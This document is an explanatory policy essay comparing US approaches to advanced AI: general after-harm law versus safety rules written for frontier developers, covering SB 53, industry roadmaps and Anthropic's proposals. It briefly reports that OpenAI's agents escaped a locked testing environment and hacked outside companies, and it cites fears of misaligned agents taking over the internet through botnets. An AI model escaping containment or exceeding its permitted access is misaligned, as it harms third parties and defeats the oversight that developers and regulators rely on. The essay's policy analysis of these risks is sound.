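# Existing Law or Frontier-Specific Safety Rules: The US Policy Split on Advanced AI

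## The two approaches and the law they start from

The United States has no federal statute that sets safety duties for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, known as frontier models. Its policymakers disagree about whether it needs one. Supporters of the existing-law position, led by technology investors, think the country should rely mainly on current laws against fraud, carelessness, discrimination and other wrongs, with narrow additions where someone shows a gap. Supporters of the frontier-rules position, who include some frontier developers, think these companies need safety duties that apply before harm occurs.

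Hardly anyone in the dispute wants AI to be free of law. They disagree about when the law should act, and on whom.

### Law after harm and law before it

Much of American law works after someone is hurt, when a prosecutor brings charges, a victim sues or an agency seeks a penalty. Other law works in advance, requiring a company to test its product, disclose what it found, submit to an audit or get official approval before it sells anything. Lawyers call the first kind *ex post* and the second *ex ante*.

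The existing-law camp relies on general law, which applies whatever technology a person uses. Fraud is deceiving someone on purpose to get money or property, and it can lead to prison as well as a civil suit. Consumer protection law bans unfair or deceptive business practices; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the state attorneys general enforce it. Negligence law makes people and companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries caused by defective products, in many cases even if nobody was careless. Negligence and product liability both belong to tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm.

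Suppose a model is very good at finding flaws in industrial software, and a hacker uses it to break into a power company's control systems and blacks out a city for four days in January.

Under general law, the hacker is the obvious target, since breaking into a computer without permission is a federal crime with or without AI. In the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register in June, President Trump told the attorney general to prioritize such cases when the intruder used AI, and to bring charges under the identity fraud and wire fraud statutes too. Victims can also sue. A clinic that lost power might sue the power company for poor security. It might also sue the model's developer for releasing such a tool without reasonable safeguards, but it would then have to persuade a court that the developer should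 be liable for what a criminal did. If the developer had advertised that its model refuses to help with hacking, the FTC might treat the advertisement as deceptive.

Tort liability compensates victims after harm has occurred. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, class it as partly preventive because the threat of paying also gives companies a motive to avoid the harm.

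A before-harm regime applies months sooner, while the same model is still inside the company. The developer or a government laboratory tests how well the model can find and exploit flaws in control software. If the results are worrying, the developer adds safeguards or holds the model back. Depending on how strict the rules are, it may also have to publish a summary of the tests, let an outside auditor check its work, or wait for an agency to approve the release, which amounts to a license.

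Parts of this already exist on a voluntary basis. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to evaluate models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS. Under Trump's June order, developers may also give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The Federal Register text states that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing. In September, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They have since promised to hire external auditors by December 31,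 but the pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Neither kind of law is better in every case. Curl and Rozenshtein think prevention matters most when harm cannot be reversed or arrives too fast for a remedy to help, as in a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Lawsuits and prosecutions also do not work against defendants the courts cannot reach, such as a foreign intelligence service. But whoever writes a preventive rule has to predict the harm, and because AI has so many uses, the rule can easily cover too much. After-harm law lets society learn from what actually goes wrong. Developers pay up front to comply with preventive rules and usually pass the cost on to customers, whereas under after-harm law victims bear their losses until a court compensates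 them, if it ever does. Curl and Rozenshtein expect a workable regime to need some of both.

### Regulating use and regulating development

What a law targets is a separate choice from when it applies. A law can regulate the use of AI, by restricting or punishing what people do with it, or its development, by placing duties on whoever trains the model. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) argued for regulating use, on behalf of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. If someone hurts another person with a hammer, Perault wrote, the law holds the attacker to account, and lawmakers do not create a separate regime for how hammers are made. He added that lawmakers did not put regulatory burdens on the protocols underneath the web and email. But federal law does control how companies design aircraft and manufacture drugs, and the camps disagree about whether a frontier model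 is more like those products or more like a hammer or an internet protocol.

Wang and Barocas (2025) make an academic version of the argument, unrelated to start-ups, in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*. They observe that the same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and help with code, and that each use carries its own risks. A rule for the model as a whole has to leave out the details that make any one use dangerous, so they recommend regulating uses and impacts.

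An AI model with the skill to help a hacker attack the power grid can also help the power company's engineers find and patch the flaw. Limiting the model's abilities would therefore restrict the engineers too, while a law against the attack would not. However, only the developer can notice the skill before anyone has used it.

People often run the two distinctions together, but all four combinations exist:

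| | Before harm | After harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Development** | A developer must test a model for hacking ability and publish the results | A blackout victim sues the developer for releasing the model carelessly |
| **Use** | A bank must check an AI lending tool for bias before using it | A prosecutor charges the hacker |

The frontier-rules position mostly concerns the top left cell. The existing-law position relies mainly on the bottom right cell, but general law also applies to development through negligence suits against developers, which don't require an AI statute.

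### How a law picks out a frontier developer

Anyone who wants to regulate AI development has to decide which developers to cover. Dangerous capability would be the natural test, but it is hard to measure before a model exists, so legislators have mostly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the leading example. The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in its training data). One trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens give

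6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26,

which is just over the line. A developer can do that sum before training starts, and much of the appeal of compute as a legal test lies there.

SB 53 then adds a revenue test, which defines a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only large ones must also publish and follow a safety framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's guide to the act, *California's SB 53*, describes the revenue threshold as a way to aim compliance requirements at the largest AI companies.

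Compute is a rough way to decide which models to regulate. Wang and Barocas concede that it is easy to define and measure, but they call such technical properties poor proxies for harm. California's legislators were also unsure of their definitions. They wrote into the act that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and they told a state department to review the definitions every year.

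SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also limits what the law covers. The risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. One of those kinds is a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. An attack on the power grid can therefore qualify if the model acts largely on its own, but it may not if a hacker directs the model step by step, however much damage the attack does.

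### Who makes the rules

Congress can set national duties for frontier developers by statute but has not done so. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of consensus partly to Trump's opposition to regulation.

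Federal agencies enforce the statutes Congress passes and write detailed rules where Congress lets them. They can sometimes use older powers to act before harm occurs. In June 2026, according to CSIS, the government used export controls to block people who are not US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The president directs the agencies through executive orders, which must rest on powers that the Constitution or a statute already grants.

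States pass their own laws. Curl and Rozenshtein count more than 1,200 AI bills introduced by state lawmakers in 2025 and almost 150 enacted, on subjects from deepfakes to rogue AI. Courts decide what negligence and product liability mean in practice, one case at a time and mostly under state law. They can also strike down a statute that conflicts with the Constitution.

Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, a principle called preemption. This is why so much of the fight over AI safety has been about who gets to write the rules. An executive order does not by itself override a state statute, so opponents of state AI laws have turned to Congress and the courts.

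### The two camps

On the existing-law side, the main actors are:

- Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups and lobbies on their behalf.
- David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI czar. Sacks reportedly called the president before Trump scaled back the June order, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*.
- The Trump administration, for most of its term.

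On the frontier-rules side:

- Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which has published a transparency framework as a template for legislators.
- Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 53 and its stricter predecessor, SB 1047.
- The sponsors of the frontier bills in Congress, among them Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer and Senator Adam Schiff.

The two camps overlap. Andreessen Horowitz accepts some disclosure about models, and Perault left room for new laws that address a demonstrated risk at a reasonable cost. The White House briefly explored government review of the most capable models before release, after Mythos proved able to find thousands of software flaws. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, a bill on audits and incident reporting for advanced AI (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national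 rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

Frontier developers also differ in what they have proposed. OpenAI called for licensing in 2023. Anthropic proposed a much less demanding framework, which CSIS ranks among the lightest of the nine laws and proposals it compared. Other developers wrote safety frameworks to govern their own work but did not offer them as models for legislation.

### Turning points, 2023 to 2026

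- **May 2023:** OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asks a Senate panel to license powerful models.
- **October 2023:** President Biden signs an executive order with reporting duties for developers of the largest models. Trump revokes it in January 2025.
- **September 2024:** Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **July 2025:** Congress drops a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and the White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
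- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **December 2025:** New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, a frontier safety law. Trump signs an order against what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" of state laws.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic restricts the release of Mythos.
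- **June 2026:** Trump signs the order on voluntary access to frontier models.
- **July 2026:** House members introduce the FRONTIER Act.
- **September 2026:** Six companies sign the White House accord. Trump also makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, which is why official documents now refer to "SI".
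- **December 2026:** Three frontier bills are before Congress, and none of them would preempt stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The accord's signatories set their first deadlines.

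## The case for relying on existing law

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) starts from the claim that using AI doesn't excuse breaking the law. Someone who uses a model to commit fraud has still committed fraud. An employer whose AI tool discriminates against applicants is still subject to civil rights law, and a company that deceives customers with AI still answers to the FTC and state attorneys general. In its nine-point proposal to Congress, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, a16z asks legislators to write this principle into statute.

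The firm argues that harm comes from what people do with a model, so the law should regulate use. Perault adds that rules on development do not directly protect consumers. Compliance rules for training make it harder for a start-up to build a model, but they do not change whether a criminal is liable for using AI to defraud someone or share intimate images without consent. Perault thinks legislators who want to protect consumers should pass laws against the conduct that harms consumers and give prosecutors the technical training to build cases.

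This argument is persuasive for crimes in which a person stands between the model and the victim, but weaker when a model acts largely on its own. The developer may then be the nearest person to hold responsible, in which case a court has to look at how the developer built and tested the model after all.

Rules on development also need to define what they cover, and AI is hard to define. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a nonprofit research group, made this point in comments to the White House science office. "AI" can mean factory software that spots defective parts or a language model that writes code, and people use it in medical diagnosis, lending, logistics and farming. ICLE thinks no single framework can govern all of that efficiently. It expects what economists call targeting errors, where a rule bans useful things while missing harmful ones.

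ICLE describes Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as covering any AI system that is a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, schooling or health care, which includes a very wide range of software. The objection to such breadth has less force against SB 53, whose compute threshold limits it to a small class of models, although even that threshold can pick out the wrong ones.

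Andreessen Horowitz is open to new laws but wants each one to address a demonstrated marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what people could already do without it. If a library book already explains how to pick a lock, a chatbot that does the same adds close to zero marginal risk, and the case for a new rule is weak. Perault counts lost competition among the drawbacks that a new law has to justify. In practice, this standard puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the rule.

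The firm's own use of the idea is weakest on cyberattacks. It accepts that AI lets people with minimal technical skill attack critical infrastructure, and that more groups could do so in future, but concludes that AI creates no "net-new incremental risk" because defenders get better tools too. This doesn't follow, because attackers could still gain more than defenders. A small clinic, for example, may take months to install a patch for a flaw that a hacker can exploit in an afternoon. Showing that the two effects cancel out would require measurements, and the roadmap contains none.

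### What the roadmap would add

The firm wants Congress to do a good deal more than leave the law alone:

| Point | Main additions |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Harmful uses | A statute confirming that AI is no shield; a search for gaps, led by the Justice Department; money and experts for enforcement |
| 2. Children | Parental consent under 13; parental controls and disclosures for ages 13 to 17; protocols for users at risk of self-harm |
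| 3. Cyber and national security | Federal testing of dangerous capabilities; freer sharing of information about misuse |
| 4. Transparency | Five "model facts" |
| 5. Federal and state roles | Congress governs development, states police harmful use |
| 6. Workers and students | Retraining, apprenticeships, AI lessons in schools |
| 7. Infrastructure | A national institute offering shared compute and data |
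| 8. Research | Grants, including for defense against cyberattacks |
| 9. Government services | Agency plans and pilot projects for using AI |

The points on workers, infrastructure, research and government services are industrial policy. Most of what bears on safety is in the first four rows.

On harmful uses, the Justice Department and other enforcement agencies would work out how current statutes apply to AI cases, identify gaps and recommend narrow fixes. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, had already urged the White House to enforce existing laws and fill gaps as needed. The roadmap adds that agencies need the budget, staff and technical expertise to bring these cases. This is an important concession because a ban on deception does little if the agency enforcing it has no one who can show what a model did. The firm does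 not say how much funding the agencies would need.

The child protections are more surprising because they apply before harm occurs. Providers would have to give parents control over settings and hours of use, tell minors that they are talking to a machine and not a licensed professional, and have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The firm argues that children are less able to protect themselves and may suffer worse consequences. Supporters of frontier rules could make a similar argument about people in a city that loses power. However, the child protections apply to the service a child uses and do not regulate how the model is trained.

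Although the investment firm warns against regulating on "speculative fear", it suggests that, for national security, a technical federal office test whether models could help carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and whether they can evade human control. CAISI already does some of this testing under voluntary agreements. The roadmap would not require developers to hand over their models or act on bad results.

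The "model facts" are the firm's answer to demands for transparency. It compares them to a nutrition label:

- who built the model
- when it came out and what period its training data covers
- its intended uses, and the kinds of input and output it handles
- the languages it supports
- its terms of service or license

A safety framework contains almost none of this. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a group that evaluates frontier models, these frameworks describe how a company will test for severe risks and how it will limit them through information security, deployment safeguards and accountability practices.

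The label for the model that is good at finding flaws in industrial software might list that it handles text and code, supports 40 languages and came out in March. That would help someone choose a product, but it would be nearly useless for judging whether the model could help black out a city. The developer's safety framework would describe how the company tests for hacking ability and what it does if the results are bad.

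Andreessen Horowitz deliberately keeps the list short, arguing that broad disclosure mandates could violate the Constitution and would burden start-ups most. The firm would also exempt "less powerful models", so its proposal needs a threshold for deciding which models are powerful, similar to those it criticizes in frontier laws.

### Sacks and the call for a slowdown

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down and asked for an antitrust exemption so that competitors could discuss how to do it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the idea. David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March and now co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, replied that nothing was stopping them.

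*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports a post in which Sacks wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is for them to agree not to build it. But he said they should stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also said they should stop pretending to need an approval process "that supersedes product liability", a line quoted in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*.

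Sacks argues that product liability and market pressure already give developers reason to make their models safe, since a company that ships a dangerous model risks lawsuits and may lose customers to a safer competitor. 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese news report on a Bloomberg interview with Sacks, adds that he agreed with former FTC chair Lina Khan, who had written that large AI companies bear product liability for their models and could face civil or even criminal cases over unsafe ones. Sacks said that making a safe product is a basic obligation, and that the companies seemed to be using safety to bargain for exemptions.

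Government approval can become a defense in court. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal premarket approval of a medical device blocks most state-law claims that the device was unsafe. If AI approval worked the same way, a developer could replace an open-ended risk of lawsuits with a single review. But Congress could also require approval and leave liability fully in place.

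People outside Sacks's camp also take liability seriously. Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo, who dislikes Sacks, called it a key issue because he sees the story of Big Tech as largely one of companies leaving costs to others. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defense of using negligence law to govern the development and release of advanced AI models. But he also calls the current regulation that applies before harm occurs "anemic" and expects tort law to be the main way of governing them until that changes, whereas Sacks would prefer that such regulation not change very much.

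Sacks's advice to the companies has a practical problem. A developer can slow down alone, and Anthropic pledged to take some steps by itself, but a company that waits while its competitors carry on may lose customers and investors. The companies could solve this by agreeing on a common pace, but antitrust law polices agreements among competitors to hold back products. Sacks invited the companies to make such an agreement but opposed the waiver that would make it legally safe. Andreessen Horowitz supports a narrower antitrust exception, for sharing information about the misuse of models in cybercrime.

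Sacks is also less opposed to regulation than the post suggests. His firm objection is to approval requirements. In the Bloomberg interview, as 凤凰网 relays it, he questioned METR's independence, then called transparency and audit standards a good idea, provided that the auditors are truly independent of the AI companies. Audit requirements apply before any harm occurs, so on this point Sacks and the supporters of frontier rules differ mainly over who the auditors should be.

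Constantin points out that Europe has adopted part of this program. From December 9, 2026, European law treats standalone software as a product, which makes its producers strictly liable for defects. But Europe combines liability with frontier rules. The EU's AI Act puts safety duties on the developers of the most capable models.

### China and an "FDA for AI"

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug, and Sacks uses "FDA for AI" to mean any regime in which an agency would have the same power over models. On a podcast in March, quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting a "permissioning regime" in Washington for both models and chips. He objected partly because he said such a regime favors big companies. By June he was stressing competition with China. He said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House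 ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead", so even a month's delay matters and the country could lose the race under an FDA-style regime.

Andreessen Horowitz had used the same argument in March 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Ramaswamy and colleagues took R1 as a warning that other countries could catch up if Washington neglected competitiveness. The gap between US and Chinese developers has stayed small enough for the argument to remain relevant. In July 2026, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) described Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, as quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

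Approval can be slow. In January 2018 General Motors asked the federal road safety agency to exempt a self-driving car from standards that assume a human driver. According to ICLE, the agency spent 15 months on the petition before it asked for public comment, and GM withdrew it in 2020 without a decision. By Sacks's numbers, 15 months is about twice as long as the American lead.

The China argument is strong against open-ended approval but weaker against a review with a deadline. Thirty days, the longest period in Trump's voluntary June order, is between a ninth and a sixth of a lead of six to nine months. Even that overstates the loss, because the developer can keep training its next model while the finished one is under review. If every model comes out a month late, the country ends up one month behind where it would have been, however many models it releases, though the developer loses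 a month of revenue and user feedback each time. The argument barely applies to publishing a safety framework, which delays nothing.

Sacks also doubts that the danger justifies any delay. In the June interview he compared AI to climate change, as another supposed catastrophe used to justify government intervention on very little evidence. In September he told CBS News that the mood was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). But he also said he was open to evidence, and he made a large exception for Anthropic's Mythos, which he described as "at the level of a cyber weapon". It would help if he and his allies said what test result or incident would persuade them that a new rule was necessary.

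### Political misuse and the value of waiting

Free-market research institutes reach similar conclusions for other reasons. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) worries less about China than about whoever controls the US government. An official who can withhold approval can punish a company the government dislikes. Londoño thinks the temptation to do so is especially strong with AI because models can produce expressive content.

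Londoño's evidence is the export controls on Mythos and Fable, which he says created "a licensing system in disguise". The administration imposed them when Anthropic decided to widen access to the models, although Trump's June order had described its evaluations as voluntary. Anthropic found the controls so hard to apply that it shut the models down for everyone. Londoño says the government relied on verbal evidence and published no expert evaluation, and that Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the controls lifted.

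The executive branch improvised a frontier licensing scheme from powers it already held, without a vote in Congress, which complicates the case for relying on existing law. Londoño dislikes FDA-style approval, but he concedes that a formal process would at least come with public reasons, technical grounds, a chance to appeal and congressional oversight. He ends by asking Congress for a statute that covers only significant risks and limits what regulators can do. That would be a narrow frontier law, though its main purpose would be to restrain the government.

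ICLE recommends "strategic forbearance", which means applying general law now, collecting evidence, and writing specific rules once regulators know more. This reasoning draws on option value, the economic idea that being able to decide later is valuable when a decision is hard to reverse and better information is expected.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a rule costs $10 billion that nobody can get back. There is a one-in-four chance that the danger is real, in which case the rule prevents $60 billion of harm. Otherwise it prevents nothing. Passing the rule today has an expected value of

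0.25 × $60 billion − $10 billion = $5 billion.

Now suppose Congress waits a year, finds out whether the danger is real, and passes the rule only if it is. If a tenth of the harm happens during that year, waiting is worth

0.25 × ($54 billion − $10 billion) = $11 billion.

Waiting does better in this example because, three times out of four, it avoids a useless rule. But that result depends on how much of the harm occurs before anyone learns that a rule is needed. With these numbers, the advantage disappears once half the harm falls in the first year. If all of it comes at once, in a single catastrophe, waiting is worth nothing. ICLE's reasoning therefore suits harms that build up gradually, such as biased lending, much better than the sudden, irreversible harms that frontier rules are meant to prevent.

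ICLE's main precedent is the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004. According to ICLE, Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from writing safety regulations for commercial human spaceflight until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. Operators had to warn passengers in writing, disclose their safety records and obtain consent, and they remained liable in tort. ICLE credits the act with helping a new industry grow while the FAA gathered flight data.

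But the FAA kept its power to license launches, investigate accidents and enforce safety standards for the general public. The only risks Congress held off regulating were those that passengers had knowingly accepted. People who lose power in January because of someone else's AI model have not accepted that risk, and the spaceflight regime required launch licenses from the start to protect bystanders like them.

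ICLE, too, wants changes to existing law. It objects to federal rules that assume a human operator, such as a standard that requires cars to have foot-operated brakes, and would replace them with performance tests. It also wants any future AI regulation to include an expiry date and a mandatory review.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call for institutional reform and more work on society's resilience to AI harms. This is a much more active program than enforcing existing laws. The researchers can still sound like allies of this camp because they expect AI's effects to arrive more slowly than its capabilities, but they see the slower pace as time to prepare.

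### Relying on liability while limiting it

If lawsuits are to replace safety rules, every protection from lawsuits weakens the plan. Sacks is consistent about this and tells developers not to ask for exemptions. Andreessen Horowitz is mostly consistent. It would let states keep hearing tort claims, but it also says judges in negligence cases should consider good-faith safeguards that match best practice for a company's industry and size. Courts already ask whether a defendant took reasonable care, but the reference to size is more contentious because a ten-person start-up could then defend itself with weaker precautions than Google would need, even if both released equally dangerous models.

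Other companies want outright protection from liability, at least in cybersecurity. In July the White House set up Gold Eagle, a Treasury-run clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities in the age of AI. According to a discussion from the think tank AEI, companies say they will not share what they know about vulnerabilities unless the law protects them. If a company admits to a security problem, customers and shareholders have grounds to sue it for negligence, and a state attorney general may also take action. A 2015 framework already offers some protection.

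This request is limited, and granting it might well make everyone safer. But it poses a problem for people who want liability to replace disclosure rules, because the companies say that fear of lawsuits discourages them from disclosing information.

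## The case for rules written for frontier developers

A court can order a developer to pay for a four-day blackout, but it cannot revive the people who died in it. Supporters of the frontier-rules position start from harms that money cannot repair. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, picks out four risks that it considers severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term:

- biological weapons
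- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research that speeds up the other three

Before release, only the developer and those it gives access can examine a model. Anthropic discovered how well Mythos could find and exploit software flaws while the model was still inside the company, and the public learned of it when Anthropic announced it. Harm can also start before release, without any customer misusing the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

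Access to a model does not guarantee that its developer understands it well. A company can miss a dangerous skill that its customers find within a week. The company also decides what to tell everyone else about the model. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei has admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

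A developer that holds a model back because of what it finds is at a disadvantage against its competitors. Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made things harder (Fortune, 2025). Karpf (2026), a critic of Amodei, agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that an unregulated race for market share leads to the worst results.

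Companies can abandon voluntary safety commitments, and some may never make them. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argued that a law would stop developers from withdrawing their voluntary disclosures as models became more powerful. Even if most developers operate safely, Amodei wrote in November 2026, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

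These premises support different degrees of regulation. Developers' private knowledge is a reason to require disclosure and outside testing, while competition and weak promises are reasons to bind every developer to the same rules. Only the prospect of irreparable harm justifies letting the government stop a release, and the evidence for such harm is partly a forecast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He may be wrong, but supporters of frontier-specific rules do not want to wait to find out.

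### Cars, aircraft and medicines

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He proposed regulating AI the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aviation. Sacks mocked the idea as a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

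Amodei's three examples are less alike than he suggests. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the government steps in afterwards with recalls. An aircraft maker needs the FAA to approve a new design, and a drug company needs the FDA to accept its clinical trials. The car comparison therefore supports a much lighter law than the one Amodei wants.

Aviation also has a long history of measurement. Engineers know how much load a wing must bear and can test one by bending it until it breaks. There is no agreed way to measure how close an AI model is to escaping human control, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology. An AI examiner could therefore approve a model simply because there is no agreed standard for rejecting it.

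Another difference between AI and aircraft favors stricter rules. An aircraft in a hangar is harmless, but OpenAI's agents did their hacking during a test. Amodei expects that the most powerful systems may one day resemble weaponizable nuclear materials more than airplanes, and that they may then need tougher regulation than he proposed in June.

His essay also gives reason for caution about approval regimes. Amodei writes that drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulators, and he wants agencies to move faster because AI will produce more and better candidates. He treats AI itself differently because it brings new dangers, while its products will mostly face regulators set up when progress was slower. That distinction is reasonable, but an AI regulator could become slow too. He estimates that powerful AI could arrive within a year or two, so a review even a quarter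 as long as the FDA's might outlast the period it was meant for.

### How Anthropic's demands grew

Anthropic asked for much less in 2025. It wanted the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, certify that they were following them, and release a system card summarizing each model's tests and their results. It said rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because evaluation methods go out of date within months.

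| | July 2025 | June 2026 | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Scope** | The largest developers, for example those with about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP that also have over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Frontier AI companies |
| **Main duties** | Safety framework, system cards | Also independent evaluation, risk reports every six months, incident reports within 15 days, a security program | Also risk assessments before training or internal use, evaluators inside the company, a waiting period |
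| **Sanctions** | A ban on lying about compliance | Fines that grow with repeated violations and global revenue; several options for blocking deployment | Government power to block releases and internal training |

The June 2026 compute threshold is a tenth of California's. The trillion-parameter model from the earlier example would exceed it twelve times over. But the financial test limits the rules to a few developers. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* listed them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

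Under this framework, each developer would hire at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the company's most capable models, and state in a published review whether it disagreed with the company's conclusions. Anthropic worried that developers would seek out lenient evaluators, so it suggested that an agency rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases.

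Anthropic was less definite about blocking models. It offered legislators a range of designs and said they could start with a lighter one. In the main design, an agency could fine a developer, bar its next models, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. But the agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe. As a further safeguard, legislators could require the agency to go to court first.

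This partly answers Londoño's concern that officials would use approval to punish companies they dislike. But it also makes the agency depend on the evaluator. If the evaluator finds a model acceptable, the agency cannot block it solely because government scientists think it could help someone black out a city.

Amodei attributed the change to events since 2025. When the dangers were vague, he wrote, a detailed law risked creating pointless paperwork while missing the real problem, so transparency came first and was meant to supply evidence for later rules. Then Mythos showed that models could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. Anthropic had itself argued for collecting evidence first, and now thought it had enough.

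Anthropic has not fully answered its own objection about outdated tests. The 2026 framework helps by requiring evaluation without fixing the methods in statute, but Anthropic admits that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist, so the profession would have to develop after the law passed.

By September Amodei wanted to slow AI development as well as test the resulting models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was the escape of OpenAI's agents, which he thought every frontier company should treat as its own failure. In 2023 he had considered a pause pointless because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had. He now wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce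 the risk.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed private organizations would test the models. Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside each company, as supervisors sometimes do at banks. Stanton reports that the government could block both training and releases, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.

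The newest element is a "speed limit" that would bar a model with significantly greater capabilities from helping to build its successors until a waiting period had passed. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He also wanted the law to moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry, though he still opposed stopping development.

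Sacks had accused the companies of wanting an approval process that supersedes product liability. Anthropic's stated position is that liability should remain. Its June framework says compliance should not give a developer immunity, and Amodei wrote in November that regulation should come "in addition to" liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

### Why not slow down alone?

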